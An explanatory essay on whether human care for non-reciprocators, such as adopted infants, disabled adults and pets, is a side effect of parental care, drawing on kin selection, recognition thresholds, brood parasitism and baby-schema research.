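# Care for those who cannot reciprocate as a side effect of parental care

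## Why care without return is an evolutionary puzzle

People spend food, money, time and sleep on others who will not repay them. A couple adopts a newborn whose parents they have never met. A mother feeds, washes and lifts a son with a profound disability every day for fifty years. The owner of a fourteen-year-old dog pays for an operation that costs more than a family holiday and may give the dog one more year. Few people find such care strange, and many would think worse of someone who refused to provide it. It is an evolutionary puzzle because natural selection preserves traits that help their bearers leave descendants, and this care seems to use up the resources needed to do that.

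One proposed solution is that this care comes from mechanisms that evolved for raising one's own young. Those mechanisms respond to features such as a round face, a cry or helplessness, which a stranger's infant, a dependent adult or a pet may also have. Care for a *non-reciprocator*, a being that cannot return a benefit or is not expected to, would then be a side effect of parental care. The term describes a relation at a particular time rather than a kind of person, since everyone starts life as a non-reciprocator and many people end life as one.

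### Counting in offspring

Biologists measure the benefits and harms of a behaviour by its effect on *fitness*, roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to have. Fitness does not measure health or the worth of a life. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that fitness can readily explain ordinary parental sacrifice. A parent that feeds young already born may leave more adult offspring than one that saves the food for itself and later broods, and a gene that makes parents more likely to give such care will then leave more copies than its alternatives.

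*Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (Trivers, 1972) defines *parental investment* as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving while lowering the parent's ability to invest in other offspring. The energy a parent uses can be a poor measure of this investment. An animal that defends its brood from a predator may use very little energy but run a high risk of death, and Trivers counts that as a large investment. The adoptive couple makes the same kind of sacrifice, since whatever they give this child they cannot give a child of their own, but they get no offspring in return.

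Hamilton's larger step was to notice that offspring are only one class of relative. A full sibling is as likely as a child to carry a copy of a given gene, with a chance of one half, so a gene can also spread by making its bearers help brothers, nieces or cousins. Biologists came to call this *kin selection*. Selection then tends to increase *inclusive fitness*, which is the number of offspring an individual would produce without help or harm from others, plus the individual's own effects on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by a coefficient of relatedness, *r*. The coefficient is one half for full siblings, one quarter for half-siblings, one eighth for cousins, and zero for anyone whose relationship is negligible.

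Hamilton's rule follows from this. A gene for helping can spread when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both in offspring. Suppose a woman has a store of food that would let her raise one more child, and that someone else could raise three more with it. If that someone is her sister, *rb* is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, and selection favours giving the food away. If the sister could raise only two more, the two sides would be equal; hence Hamilton's remark that his model organisms would die for "more than two brothers" but never for one. If the recipient is a stranger, *rb* is 0 × 3 = 0. Raising the benefit to three hundred children changes nothing.

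The opening cases fail to satisfy the rule for different reasons. For the adopted infant, *r* is zero, although *b* may be very large because care can decide whether the child lives. The disabled son is as closely related to his mother as any child could be, but *b* counts offspring. If he will have none, *b* stays near zero however much longer and happier her care makes his life. Kinship does not apply to the dog because kin selection cannot work across species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives this as the reason it lists virtually no genuine cases of biological altruism between species.

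Hamilton observed in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964) that an animal past breeding has no further offspring to lose, so selection favours helping even distant relatives. A mother of seventy may therefore give up little fitness by looking after her son, unless her grandchildren receive less help as a result. That would explain why selection did not remove the behaviour, but not why it exists.

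Hamilton derived the rule for a simplified population, with random mating and weak selection, and biologists still argue about how far it extends. He later replaced genealogical relatedness with the statistical association between the genes of helper and recipient, whatever its cause. Indiscriminate helpers still do badly under this broader version, as a small model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biological altruism shows. Organisms meet in pairs. Two altruists get 11 units of fitness each and two selfish types get 5 each; in a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist nothing. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish types 12.5, so altruism dies out. If like always meets like, the averages are 11 and 5, and altruism spreads. The outcome depends on whether help goes to other altruists more often than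 it would by chance. A couple who accept whichever infant an agency offers them are not directing their help in this way.

### Repayment

Trivers argued in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971) that an animal may still gain by helping a non-relative if the other is likely to help it later. Vampire bats are a possible example. A bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days, and bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for companions that have not. Gerald Wilkinson and his colleagues found that the bats shared mostly with close associates, and more readily with those that had recently shared with them.

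Such an arrangement requires partners to meet repeatedly and recognise each other, so that each can withhold help from a partner that took and did not give. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that did best in a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, cooperates at the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move. If the partner never returns anything, it helps once and stops. Trivers used "non-reciprocator" as another word for a cheat. An infant or an old dog is not cheating anyone, but the helper still loses *c* and gets nothing back. Reciprocity thus gives the carer no reason to continue, and a mechanism tuned to it would favour stopping.

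Some recipients do give something back. A dog offers company and may have guarded the house when it was young, and an adopted child may support its parents when they are old. But reciprocal altruism can explain the care only if the return raises the carer's own lifetime fitness, and support that arrives after the childbearing years is less likely to do that. Onlookers may also reward a carer with trust or good standing, but that repayment comes from someone other than the beneficiary and belongs to a rival explanation.

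Parental care, unlike reciprocity, does not depend on the baby repaying its parents. Selection for raising young had to produce carers who help without requiring anything in return, because the parents' genes benefit from the child's survival and not from any favour the child does them. Of the forms of help that evolution readily explains, parental care looks most like the care in the opening cases.

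### The cause of a trait and the motive behind an act

This does not imply that parents calculate the benefit to their genes. An evolutionary explanation covers why a trait spread among ancestors, while a psychological one covers what motivates a person now. A mother gets up at three in the morning because her child is crying and she wants to ease his distress, and she need not be thinking about genes.

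Biologists and philosophers use the word "altruism" for different things, which has caused confusion here. For a biologist, behaviour is altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's. Sterile worker ants qualify, because this definition doesn't require a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the usual philosophical sense, in which a person is altruistic if she has an *ultimate desire* for someone else's well-being, meaning a desire she does not hold merely as a means to something else. Wanting to walk to Main Street because the best espresso is there is an instrumental desire, while wanting a friend's pain to end for its own sake is an ultimate one.

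In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued that neither psychological nor biological altruism implies the other, using parents as their main example. Selection may well have led parents to want their children's welfare for its own sake. Such parents are altruists in the psychological sense, but usually not in the biological sense, because their own fitness depends on their children surviving. A parent's love can therefore be wholly unselfish even though it helps pass on the parent's genes. The biologist Michael Ghiselin confused the two senses when he wrote "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed", treating the reason a motive evolved as if it were a second, hidden motive.

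In *Review of Unto Others*, Blackmore complained that parental care is a poor main example because it is the least peculiar kind of human caring and the easiest for evolution to explain. That is a fair criticism of the book. But because parental care is easy to explain, it is a good starting point for explaining the harder cases, provided that the step from one's own child to a stranger's can be justified.

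A more recent proposal, by Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019), sorts desires for another's good by the process that produced them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empirical approaches describes it, they count a desire as a lesser, "non-classical" kind of altruism if the person acquired it because having it brought her rewards, or if it comes from a mechanism that selection favoured only for its bearer's own fitness. If the desire arose by accident, as an unselected by-product of other motives, they consider it free of egoism. This seems to imply, oddly, that love for an adopted child, if it is such a by-product, is purer altruism than love for a child of one's own. One could reply that both loves come from the same mechanism and so must be equally egoistic, or take this oddity as a sign that a desire's origin does not determine how pure it is. Either way, calling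 care for strangers a side effect does not make it any less sincere.

### Adaptation, byproduct and misfire

An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because of its effect on fitness, such as the flinch that protects the eyes from an object flying at the face. A *byproduct* is a trait that exists because it comes with an adaptation, not because selection favoured it. The redness of blood is a byproduct of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen and happens to be red. A *misfire* occurs when an adaptation responds to something outside the range for which it evolved, as when a cinema audience flinches at a ball flying towards the camera. The tendency to flinch at films is a byproduct, and each such flinch is a misfire. The term "misfire" does not imply that the person has done anything wrong.

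Misfires occur because animals cannot perceive the facts that matter to selection, such as relatedness. They rely instead on a *cue*, a perceptible feature that stands in for the hidden fact. For many birds, the cue is that a chick is in the nest, which usually works but fails when a cuckoo lays there. Kin selection requires only that help mostly reaches relatives, and a rough cue can achieve that.

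Hamilton had already used error as an explanation. In a closing section headed "Anomalies", he discussed reports of animals helping when his theory did not predict it, including adult birds feeding the young of other species. He classed these as "biological error", a rare event in an unusual situation. Where help between species occurred regularly, he advised suspecting that it had been misread. The helper might be receiving a hidden benefit in return, or being deceived as a cuckoo's hosts are. Human adoption and pet-keeping are neither rare nor confined to unusual situations, so by his standard we should be suspicious of calling them errors. A theorist who can attribute every exception to error, hidden benefit or parasitism will never meet a counterexample, so calling a behaviour a "misfire" requires evidence beyond the failure of Hamilton's rule to predict it.

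The side-effect explanation must also account for how much this care can disadvantage the carer. The redness of blood is a harmless side effect, but years spent on an unrelated child take a great deal of time and effort away from one's own reproduction. Hamilton reasoned that if an animal helps all its neighbours alike, a mutation that makes it reserve help for close relatives will spread. Selection should therefore have reduced misdirected care, and many parents do learn to tell their own young from others, though they make mistakes. For misdirected care to persist, it must have been rare or done little harm to our ancestors' reproduction, or sharper discrimination must have had drawbacks of its own, such as the rejection of one's own child.

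### Four claims in one

The idea that care for non-reciprocators is a side effect of parental care contains four separate claims:

1. Natural selection shaped the mechanism for raising young.
2. The mechanism responds to cues that beings other than one's own young can also present.
3. Selection did not favour the response to those other beings in its own right.
4. A mind without that history would lack the response.

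Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, selection might have shaped a mechanism for raising young that birth hormones switch on and that then attaches the parent to a single infant, leaving the parent indifferent to every other crying baby. In that case, the claim about origins would be true and the claim about shared cues would be false.

Even if the cues are as general as the thesis requires, selection may still have favoured the wider response once it existed. If the infants within earshot were mostly nieces, nephews and cousins, answering their cries would have raised inclusive fitness, much as "helper" birds gain by feeding the chicks of a related pair. *Alloparental care*, the care of young by individuals other than their parents, would then be an adaptation rather than a byproduct. Tenderness towards a neighbour's baby could be an adaptation even if tenderness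 towards a dog is a byproduct.

The claim about other minds is the most ambitious, and it does not follow even if human care for strangers is purely an accident of parenthood. A trait is *contingent* if it depends on the particulars of one history, and *convergent* if many different starting points and processes lead to it. A trait that arose by accident in our lineage could still be convergent. For example, an intelligent species descended from something like sea turtles, which bury their eggs and leave, might come to care for the helpless through learning, because attending to others had brought rewards, or through reasoning about what suffering is like for the one who suffers. Observations of human carers alone cannot rule this out, because every human comes from a lineage in which somebody raised the young in every generation.

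## How parents recognise their young, and why they make mistakes

No animal can perceive relatedness, so parents have to rely on cues. The simplest is place. Reed warblers, small songbirds of European marshes, feed any chick in their nest. Animals that live together for a long time can use familiarity, and others compare physical traits. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reviews research showing that rodents treat relatives differently from strangers even if they grew up apart, apparently by matching smells or looks. People can pick out kin by physical features somewhat better than chance. For a mammalian mother, the presence of a newborn beside her after she gives birth is an especially good cue that it is hers.

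Animals can refine such cues by learning, but they cannot learn all of them, because an animal would already have to know who its kin were to discover from experience which features go with kinship. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, concluded that selection must have built in the core cues, and that these cues must have reliably gone with relatedness among our ancestors.

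### What siblings go by

Lieberman and colleagues studied siblings, who face much the same problem as parents. They proposed that people estimate, not necessarily consciously, how closely they are related to each familiar person, and that this estimate affects both how much they help the person and how repellent they find the thought of sex with them. The first of two cues is having seen your mother care for the other person as a newborn, since among foragers a baby your mother breastfed was almost certainly your brother or sister. Only older siblings can have seen this, so younger ones rely on the second cue, how long the two lived together while growing up.

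Rearing children apart to test this would be unethical, so the researchers gave questionnaires to more than 600 participants. In the part on altruism, 154 people aged 16 to 21 described 287 sibling pairs. They reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Other participants rated their disgust at imagined sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked how wrong they considered incest between other people.

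Younger siblings helped an older sibling more, and felt more sexual aversion towards them, the longer the two had lived together. Older siblings who had the maternal cue helped a lot regardless of how long they had lived with the younger one. Across 128 pairs in which an older sibling described a younger one, the maternal cue correlated with altruism at 0.32, and at 0.22 after controlling for time spent living together. Time spent living together correlated with altruism at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after controlling for the maternal cue.

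Time spent living together also predicted help and aversion when participants believed the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. So a cue can still affect how people treat someone they know is unrelated. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* also found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness.

The evidence for the maternal cue is indirect. The researchers counted the cue as present if the participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain that they had the same mother, which was true of 84% of older siblings. They did not ask whether participants had watched their mother nurse the baby. The other 16% may have come from families that differed in other ways. Siblings also return favours, so years of living together might build a habit of exchange, although that would not explain the sexual aversion. Later support for the findings on aversion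 has been mixed. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found the expected pattern for people who had lived with a sibling of the same sex but not for those who had lived with one of the opposite sex, and its sample was too small to establish why.

### Caring when relatedness is uncertain

Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, treats relatedness as known. Suppose instead that a mother meets an infant that may or may not be hers, and let *p* be the chance that it is. If it is hers, caring for it adds *r* × *b* to her inclusive fitness. If it is a stranger's, caring for it adds nothing. She pays *c* either way, so on average care pays when

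*p* × *r* × *b* > *c*

As an illustration with invented numbers, let *r* be 0.5, *b* 10 and *c* 1, and let 30 of every 100 infants that the mother meets be her own. She responds to a cue, perhaps a certain kind of cry, that 90% of her own infants and 60% of the others have. So 27 of her own infants and 42 of the others have the cue, and the chance *p* that an infant with the cue is hers is 27/69, or about 0.39. The expected benefit is 0.39 × 0.5 × 10, or about 1.96, which is greater than *c*. She therefore does better by responding to the cue, even though about 61% of her care goes to other mothers' young.

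A second check that screens out every stranger would save her the 42 units she was losing by caring for them. But each time it wrongly rejects one of her own young, she loses 4 units, the 5 she would have gained minus the 1 that care would have taken. The check therefore benefits her only if it rejects fewer than 10.5 of her 27 young that have the cue, or about 39%.

That allows for a lot of misdirected care. An animal in this position would benefit from even a crude way of recognising its young, so the example does not show that this much misdirected care would persist indefinitely under selection. It does show that the number of mistakes matters less than whether the animal can avoid them in a way that harms its reproduction less than the mistakes do.

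### Where to set the threshold

Most cues vary by degree. A chick's call may be more or less like those of the parent's own brood, and the calls of strangers' chicks overlap with them. The parent therefore needs a threshold of similarity above which it accepts a chick. A lenient threshold leads to *acceptance errors*, such as feeding a stranger's chick, and a strict one leads to *rejection errors*, such as starving its own. As long as the calls overlap, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

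In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve worked out that the best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of individual and how much harm each kind of error does. Honeybee guards, for example, admit more bees from both their own and other colonies when nectar is plentiful and robbery does less harm. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) found 361 papers that cited the theory, of which 45 had drawn a testable hypothesis from it. About four in five of those 45 got the results the theory predicted, and 9% contradicted it. Reeve co-wrote the review, and most of this literature concerns insects. Only about 8% of the papers on kin recognition dealt with parents and offspring.

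### Cuckoos, cowbirds and their hosts

Brood parasites are animals that get others to raise their young, and some writers have compared pets to them. A female common cuckoo removes one egg from another bird's nest and lays her own in its place in less than ten seconds. Her chick hatches first and, while still naked and blind, pushes the remaining eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks, during which it grows to six times their weight.

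Many hosts defend themselves by throwing out eggs that look wrong, and Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, calculated when this benefits reed warblers. A pair that accepts every egg raises the equivalent of four eggs if no cuckoo has visited and none if one has. A pair that rejects suspicious eggs will sometimes throw out the wrong one, because the cuckoo's egg closely resembles theirs, and Davies put the rate of such errors at 30%. After a cuckoo's visit, a rejecting pair saves 1.75 eggs on average, but in an untouched nest its mistakes reduce the clutch from 4 to 3.6. Rejecting is therefore better than accepting only if cuckoos visit more than 19% of nests. Across Britain they visited about 6%, and the warblers accepted 97% of model eggs that resembled their own.

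This calculation assumes that warblers make the same mistakes whether or not a cuckoo has visited. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* disputes this for hosts in general, because most studies find no harm to hosts from rejecting eggs, and researchers have hardly ever recorded a host throwing out its own eggs in an untouched nest. If warblers make no such mistakes, they don't lose the 0.4 eggs, and rejection benefits them however rare cuckoos are.

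Reed warblers behave as though rejecting eggs has a downside. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, followed one English population as local cuckoos declined and the proportion of nests with a cuckoo's egg fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 model eggs that looked unlike their own in the mid-1980s, but only 11 of 59 in 2012. Most of the drop came within twelve years, which Davies considered too fast for genetic change, so the birds were probably adjusting their behaviour to the risk. In the 1980s, pairs were also more likely to reject look-alike eggs after seeing a model cuckoo at the nest (9 of 23, compared with 1 of 25 in ordinary conditions). Reeve's theory predicts this kind of shift in threshold.

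Other hosts have no such defence. The dunnock lays plain turquoise eggs and accepts the cuckoo's brown-speckled one. Among hosts of the parasitic cowbirds of the Americas, 27 of 51 species nearly always accept eggs unlike their own, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Davies considered two explanations. The first is evolutionary lag, in which rejecting the eggs would benefit the host but has not yet evolved. Brown-headed cowbirds have spread across North America over the past two centuries as people cleared the forests. The grassland birds that have lived alongside them longest reject more eggs than forest birds that met them recently. Rejection is also more common where a cowbird chick does more damage, but only among the older hosts.

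The second explanation is that some hosts do better by accepting the foreign egg. A bird with a small bill may be unable to remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg, and can only abandon the nest or raise the cowbird alongside some of its own young. Magpies may have even less choice, since experiments suggest that great spotted cuckoos destroy the broods of magpies that reject cuckoo eggs.

A host may accept a foreign egg even after noticing it. *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* cites an experiment on rufous-tailed scrub robins, which can easily lift a foreign egg out of the nest. In 55% of cases, they pecked at the egg and then left it there. Mistaken identity therefore does not explain all misdirected care. It cannot explain why a human adopts a child she knows is not biologically hers.

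### Why warblers reject eggs but feed the chick

Warblers that can detect a slightly unusual egg will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own chicks. Grim, Kleven and Mikulica (2003) noted in *Nestling discrimination without recognition* that nobody had ever reported a European host of the common cuckoo rejecting a cuckoo chick.

The likely reason is how hosts learn to recognise their eggs. Birds learn what their eggs look like from those in their own nest, so they use location as a rough cue to learn a more precise one, appearance. First-time breeders among great reed warblers rarely reject foreign eggs, and *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs* found that older birds reject them more often. A bird that finds a cuckoo's egg in its first clutch will learn to accept that egg as its own, but it also learns to recognise its real ones and loses fairly little.

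The same method would be disastrous with chicks, because the young cuckoo is alone in the nest by the time the parents could learn anything. A pair parasitised in its first season would learn to recognise cuckoo chicks as its own and would reject its real young every year afterwards. In a model that Davies describes, birds that accept any chick in their nest leave more young than birds that learn. American coots can make this kind of mistake, because they judge later chicks against the first to hatch. When experimenters made sure the first to hatch was another pair's, the parents discriminated against their own chicks.

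This explanation also accounts for why some parasites look more like the host's chicks than others do. Learning is safer for the host when the parasite grows up beside the host's own chicks, and parasites raised this way tend to resemble those chicks. Vidua finch nestlings, for example, have the same mouth patterns as the host nestlings around them.

Even when parents follow simple rules, their response can depend on how strong a cue is. Reed warblers gave less food to a single blackbird chick than to a cuckoo chick of the same weight. When experimenters played cuckoo begging calls from a loudspeaker beside the nest, the warblers fed the blackbird as much as they would a cuckoo. A cuckoo chick calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood, and recordings of a brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

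An artificial object can be a *supernormal stimulus*, meaning that it provokes a stronger response than the natural object for which the response evolved. Herring gulls, for example, preferred a slightly larger and more finely speckled model egg to their own. Such preferences can arise because selection acted only on responses to eggs that gulls lay. If favouring larger eggs did no harm within that range, selection did not stop the preference from extending beyond it. The same could be true of adults' response to infantile faces, some of which have larger eyes than any baby. The cuckoo's call is a more doubtful example, because it gets the chick only about as much food as an average brood would receive, although the hosts can work harder than that for a short time.

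### When selection removes the mistakes

Selection should reduce misdirected care when that care greatly lowers a parent's survival or later reproduction, strangers' young turn up often, and some cue lets parents tell them apart from their own young without often rejecting their own by mistake. Parents must also differ genetically in how well they discriminate, because otherwise selection cannot improve this ability.

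The young themselves can affect how reliable the cues are. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, modelled recognition as a contest between a parent, its own offspring and an impostor, each of which can put effort into making recognition succeed or fail. When all three make some effort, the chance that the parent chooses correctly settles at

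1 / (1 + *jk*)

where *k* is the impostor's stake in the outcome divided by the offspring's stake, and *j* is how often impostors find themselves in such a contest divided by how often offspring do. If both ratios are 3, the parent chooses correctly only one time in ten. Surprisingly, the parent's own stake makes no difference, because any extra effort it puts into recognition allows its offspring to put in correspondingly less.

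In many bird species, a male feeds chicks in his nest that another male fathered. If he recognised such a chick, it might die, while his own chicks would get only a little more food, so the unrelated chick has far more at stake than his own. Swallows, gulls, penguins, seals and bats that breed in crowded colonies recognise their young accurately. Sheehan and Reeve argue that a wandering youngster in these colonies loses only one meal when an adult turns it away, since it can return to its parents. They inferred these stakes rather than measuring them, and their model leaves out relatedness, so its fit with familiar cases is suggestive at best.

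The mix of infants a parent meets matters in both theories. In the table below, the mother from the earlier example keeps the same rule, and only the proportion of her own young among the infants she meets changes.

| Her own young among infants met | Chance that an infant with the cue is hers | Expected benefit, against a cost of 1 | Care that goes to others' young | Own young with the cue that a perfect screen against strangers could reject and still pay |
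|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.93 | 4.66 | 7% | under 2% |
| 30% | 0.39 | 1.96 | 61% | under 39% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.71 | 86% | any proportion short of all |

When other parents' young are rare, misdirected care does so little harm that selection against mistakes is weakest, and only an almost flawless check would be worth having. As they become more common, a check is worthwhile even if it makes many errors. Once fewer than about one in seven of the infants a mother meets are her own, she would do better to ignore the cue altogether. A parent that can judge the risk, as reed warblers can, may adjust within its lifetime. A parent with a fixed rule will keep following it until selection changes the rule. The forest hosts of cowbirds seem to be in this position, and some researchers think that modern people are in a similar one.

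All these figures hold only if the other infants are unrelated to the mother. Suppose that in the 30% case half of the 42 others with the cue are her nieces and nephews, with an *r* of 0.25. Caring for those 21 yields 21 × 0.25 × 10 = 52.5 units, which is more than the 42 units used in caring for the whole group. A mother who recognised her own children perfectly and cared for no one else would then do worse than one who answered every cry.

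## Infant features that prompt care

The best-known cue that prompts care in humans is the *baby schema*, a set of infant features that the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described in 1943. He claimed that these features make adults feel tenderness and an urge to look after the child, and that dolls and animals with the same features have the same effect.

### Lorenz's proposal

*Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates Lorenz's list of features from the German: a large head, a domed forehead that dominates the face, large eyes below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft and springy skin, and chubby cheeks. He later added clumsy movement. Most researchers now include a small nose and mouth, which appear in his drawings but not in his list. The drawings pair a child, a jerboa, a Pekinese and a robin with a man, a hare, a hound and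 a golden oriole. All the animals are adults, so Lorenz was comparing cute animals with less cute ones rather than young animals with old ones. He thought a young animal's cuteness depended only on how many of these features it had and how pronounced they were.

Lorenz explained the response to infant features as an *innate releasing mechanism*, in which a particular stimulus sets off behaviour that the animal did not have to learn. In *The Companion in the Bird's World*, Lorenz (1937) gave the example of the tick, which tries to bite anything that smells of butyric acid and has a temperature of about 37°C. Mammals usually meet both conditions, but a tick would also try to bite a warm object with the same smell. Lorenz considered it typical of instinct that such a simple combination of stimuli could set off complicated behaviour. Tenderness towards babies seems to fit this pattern, since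 a few features produce a distinctive feeling and an urge to act, even towards a doll.

This is weak evidence that the response is innate, because learned responses also spread to similar objects. Someone bitten by one dog may come to fear all dogs. Lorenz also relied on his own impressions of which animals looked cute and took no systematic measurements.

### Neoteny and Mickey Mouse

*Neoteny* is the retention of juvenile features in the adults of a species or breed. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould illustrated it with Mickey Mouse, who squeezes and twists farm animals to make them play a tune in *Steamboat Willie* (1928). Mickey became better behaved over the next fifty years, and Gould showed in *Mickey Mouse Meets Konrad Lorenz* (1979) that he also came to look younger. Gould measured drawings from three periods with callipers. Mickey's eyes grew from 27% to 42% of the length of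 his head, and his head from 42.7% to 48.1% of the length of his body. His ears moved back, which gave him a more rounded forehead. Mortimer, a disreputable rival for Minnie, had a head only 29% as long as his body. His snout was 80% as long as his head, while Mickey's was 49%.

Gould suspected that Disney's artists had discovered Lorenz's principle without realising it. We cannot tell from the drawings how much of Mickey's appeal came from his looks, because his behaviour improved over the same period. Gould also left open whether people inherit their affection for babyish features or learn it.

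His essay also explains why babies look the way they do. The brain grows early and then slows down, the eyes hardly grow after birth, and the jaw keeps growing for years. A human infant would therefore have large eyes and a bulging forehead even if no adult had ever found them appealing. Infants of the other great apes also have rounder faces than adults, with relatively large eyes set lower down. Because growth produces these proportions, they are a reliable cue to age but don't show whose child it is. Kawaguchi and Waller found no research on whether the same proportions attract care in other species. In chimpanzees, face colour seems to matter more than face shape for telling infants from adults.

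### Altering infants' faces

Real babies differ in many ways besides the baby schema, so ratings of ordinary photographs cannot show which features make a baby cute. In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking*, Glocker, Langleben and colleagues addressed this problem by using three versions of the same face. They measured 40 photographs of infants aged 7 to 13 months to find the average proportions. They then altered 17 of the faces, making one version with more baby schema (a rounder face, higher forehead, larger eyes, and smaller nose and mouth) and one with less. They kept each measure within two standard deviations of the average so that the faces would look natural.

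The researchers recruited 122 American undergraduates and analysed the answers of 106. Each student saw all 51 pictures for four seconds each. One group of 62 rated how cute each infant was on a five-point scale, and the other 44 rated how much they wanted to take care of it. Both groups gave the highest ratings to the faces altered to have more baby schema and the lowest to those altered to have less. Men and women did not differ in their ratings of cuteness. In the group that rated caretaking, women wanted to care for the enhanced infants more than for the unaltered ones, while the 19 men showed no such difference.

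This is good evidence that facial proportions affect both judgements, since hairstyle, eye colour and expression stayed the same across versions. But the researchers told participants that they would see each infant in several versions, which may have drawn their attention to the differences. Because nobody gave both ratings, the experiment also cannot show whether the people who found a face cuter were the same people who wanted to care for it.

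Glocker, Langleben and colleagues (2009), in *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women*, showed the same pictures to 16 women without children, aged 20 to 28, while scanning their brains. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating reward, increased with the amount of baby schema. The enhanced faces produced more activity there than the unaltered ones, which did not differ reliably from the reduced ones. Two studies by another group, which tested mothers in their twenties to forties, found no effect of baby schema on brain activity. Parenthood might explain the disagreement, although studies comparing how parents and non-parents respond to infants have also had mixed results.

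Glocker and colleagues concluded that baby schema could motivate people to care for any infant "regardless of kinship". Their results show that an unfamiliar infant's face is enough to produce a response, but none of the women saw a relative's child, so the study did not test whether kinship makes a difference.

### Puppies, kittens and cars

The response extends to other species, as Lorenz thought. In *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014) showed children aged three to six altered faces of humans, dogs and cats. The children looked longer at the versions with more baby schema, whatever the species.

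People may judge babies and puppies by a common standard. After looking at a series of cute infants, people find the next infant less cute. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* found that looking at puppies also shifted ratings of human infants, which would not be expected if people judged the two by entirely separate standards.

In *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species*, Golle, Probst and colleagues (2015) showed 180 white volunteers aged 15 to 68 pairs of faces and asked which infant or puppy they would give a toy to and which they would adopt. Each volunteer saw only white infants, only African infants or only puppies, in pairs where other people had rated one face as much cuter. Under the researchers' model, a typical volunteer would adopt the cuter puppy about 88% of the time, the cuter African infant 80% and the cuter white infant 77%. The results show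 that cuteness matters within each category, but because nobody had to choose between a baby and a puppy, they don't show that people ignore the category.

The researchers also measured the faces using Glocker's method. Among the white infants, the cuter ones had wider faces and relatively higher foreheads, as expected. Among the African infants and the puppies, the cute and less cute faces did not differ reliably on any of the six measures. The raters had still largely agreed on which were cute, so other features must have influenced their judgments. Eye size is another weak point in the standard list. Kawaguchi and Waller note that eye size alone correlates poorly with cuteness, and that in the photographs used by Borgi and colleagues, kittens had slightly narrower eyes relative to their faces than adult cats. Children find kittens with enlarged eyes cuter, even though the enlargement doesn't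 make them look more like real kittens.

Infant features can make even inanimate objects more appealing. *Isn't It Cute* reports that 57 people responded more positively to pictures of cars with babyish fronts, including enlarged headlights, than to the original designs. The researchers recorded facial muscle activity as well as ratings, so the finding doesn't depend only on what people said.

### Cries, smell, size and clumsiness

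Researchers have mostly studied faces, partly because photographs are easy to alter. *That brachycephalic look* lists body shape, voice, skin texture, hair colour and style of movement among the things that make someone seem cute, but describes the face as the most influential. Few researchers have studied the clumsy movements on Lorenz's list. The list concerns proportions rather than size, and an animal may not need to be small to seem cute. Gould repeated Lorenz's observation that German gives diminutive names to animals with babyish features, such as *Eichhörnchen* for the squirrel, even when they are larger than relatives that lack those features.

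A baby's cry is usually unpleasant, so an adult may respond to stop it, whereas a cute face attracts people even when the baby needs nothing. A cry can also change from one minute to the next. Montoya, Landi and colleagues were able to sort cries by level of distress in *Regional Brain Responses in Nulliparous Women to Emotional Infant Stimuli* (2012), but a round forehead looks the same whether the baby is hungry or fed. Cries are therefore a better cue than the face to need at a given moment, though the face is a better cue to age. Adults seem to associate infants' voices with positive feelings, but *The GIVE Database* (2026) describes the cuteness of babies' pleasant sounds as largely unexplored.

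Some researchers have proposed a baby schema for smell. According to *The scent of cuteness*, people would then have to respond more positively to the smell of infants than to that of older children, and this would have to be true of women without children as well as mothers. Otherwise, a mother's pleasure in her baby's smell could just reflect her familiarity with that baby. The paper judged that earlier studies did not meet these conditions.

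### Recent tests of the baby schema

The social setting also slightly affects how cute something looks. In *Beyond the baby schema*, Ohashi and Nittono (2026) showed 198 people in Japan and 199 in the United States photographs of a toy panda or triceratops, or of a plain cylindrical pillow. In half the pictures, a person whose face was out of view held the object. People in both countries rated the toys as far cuter than the pillows. In the combined data, they rated objects as slightly cuter when someone held them, but in Japan alone the effect was too small to be reliable. Participants' scores on an empathy questionnaire did not predict their ratings, although some earlier studies had found that people with more *empathic concern*, or feeling for another in need, were more sensitive to cuteness.

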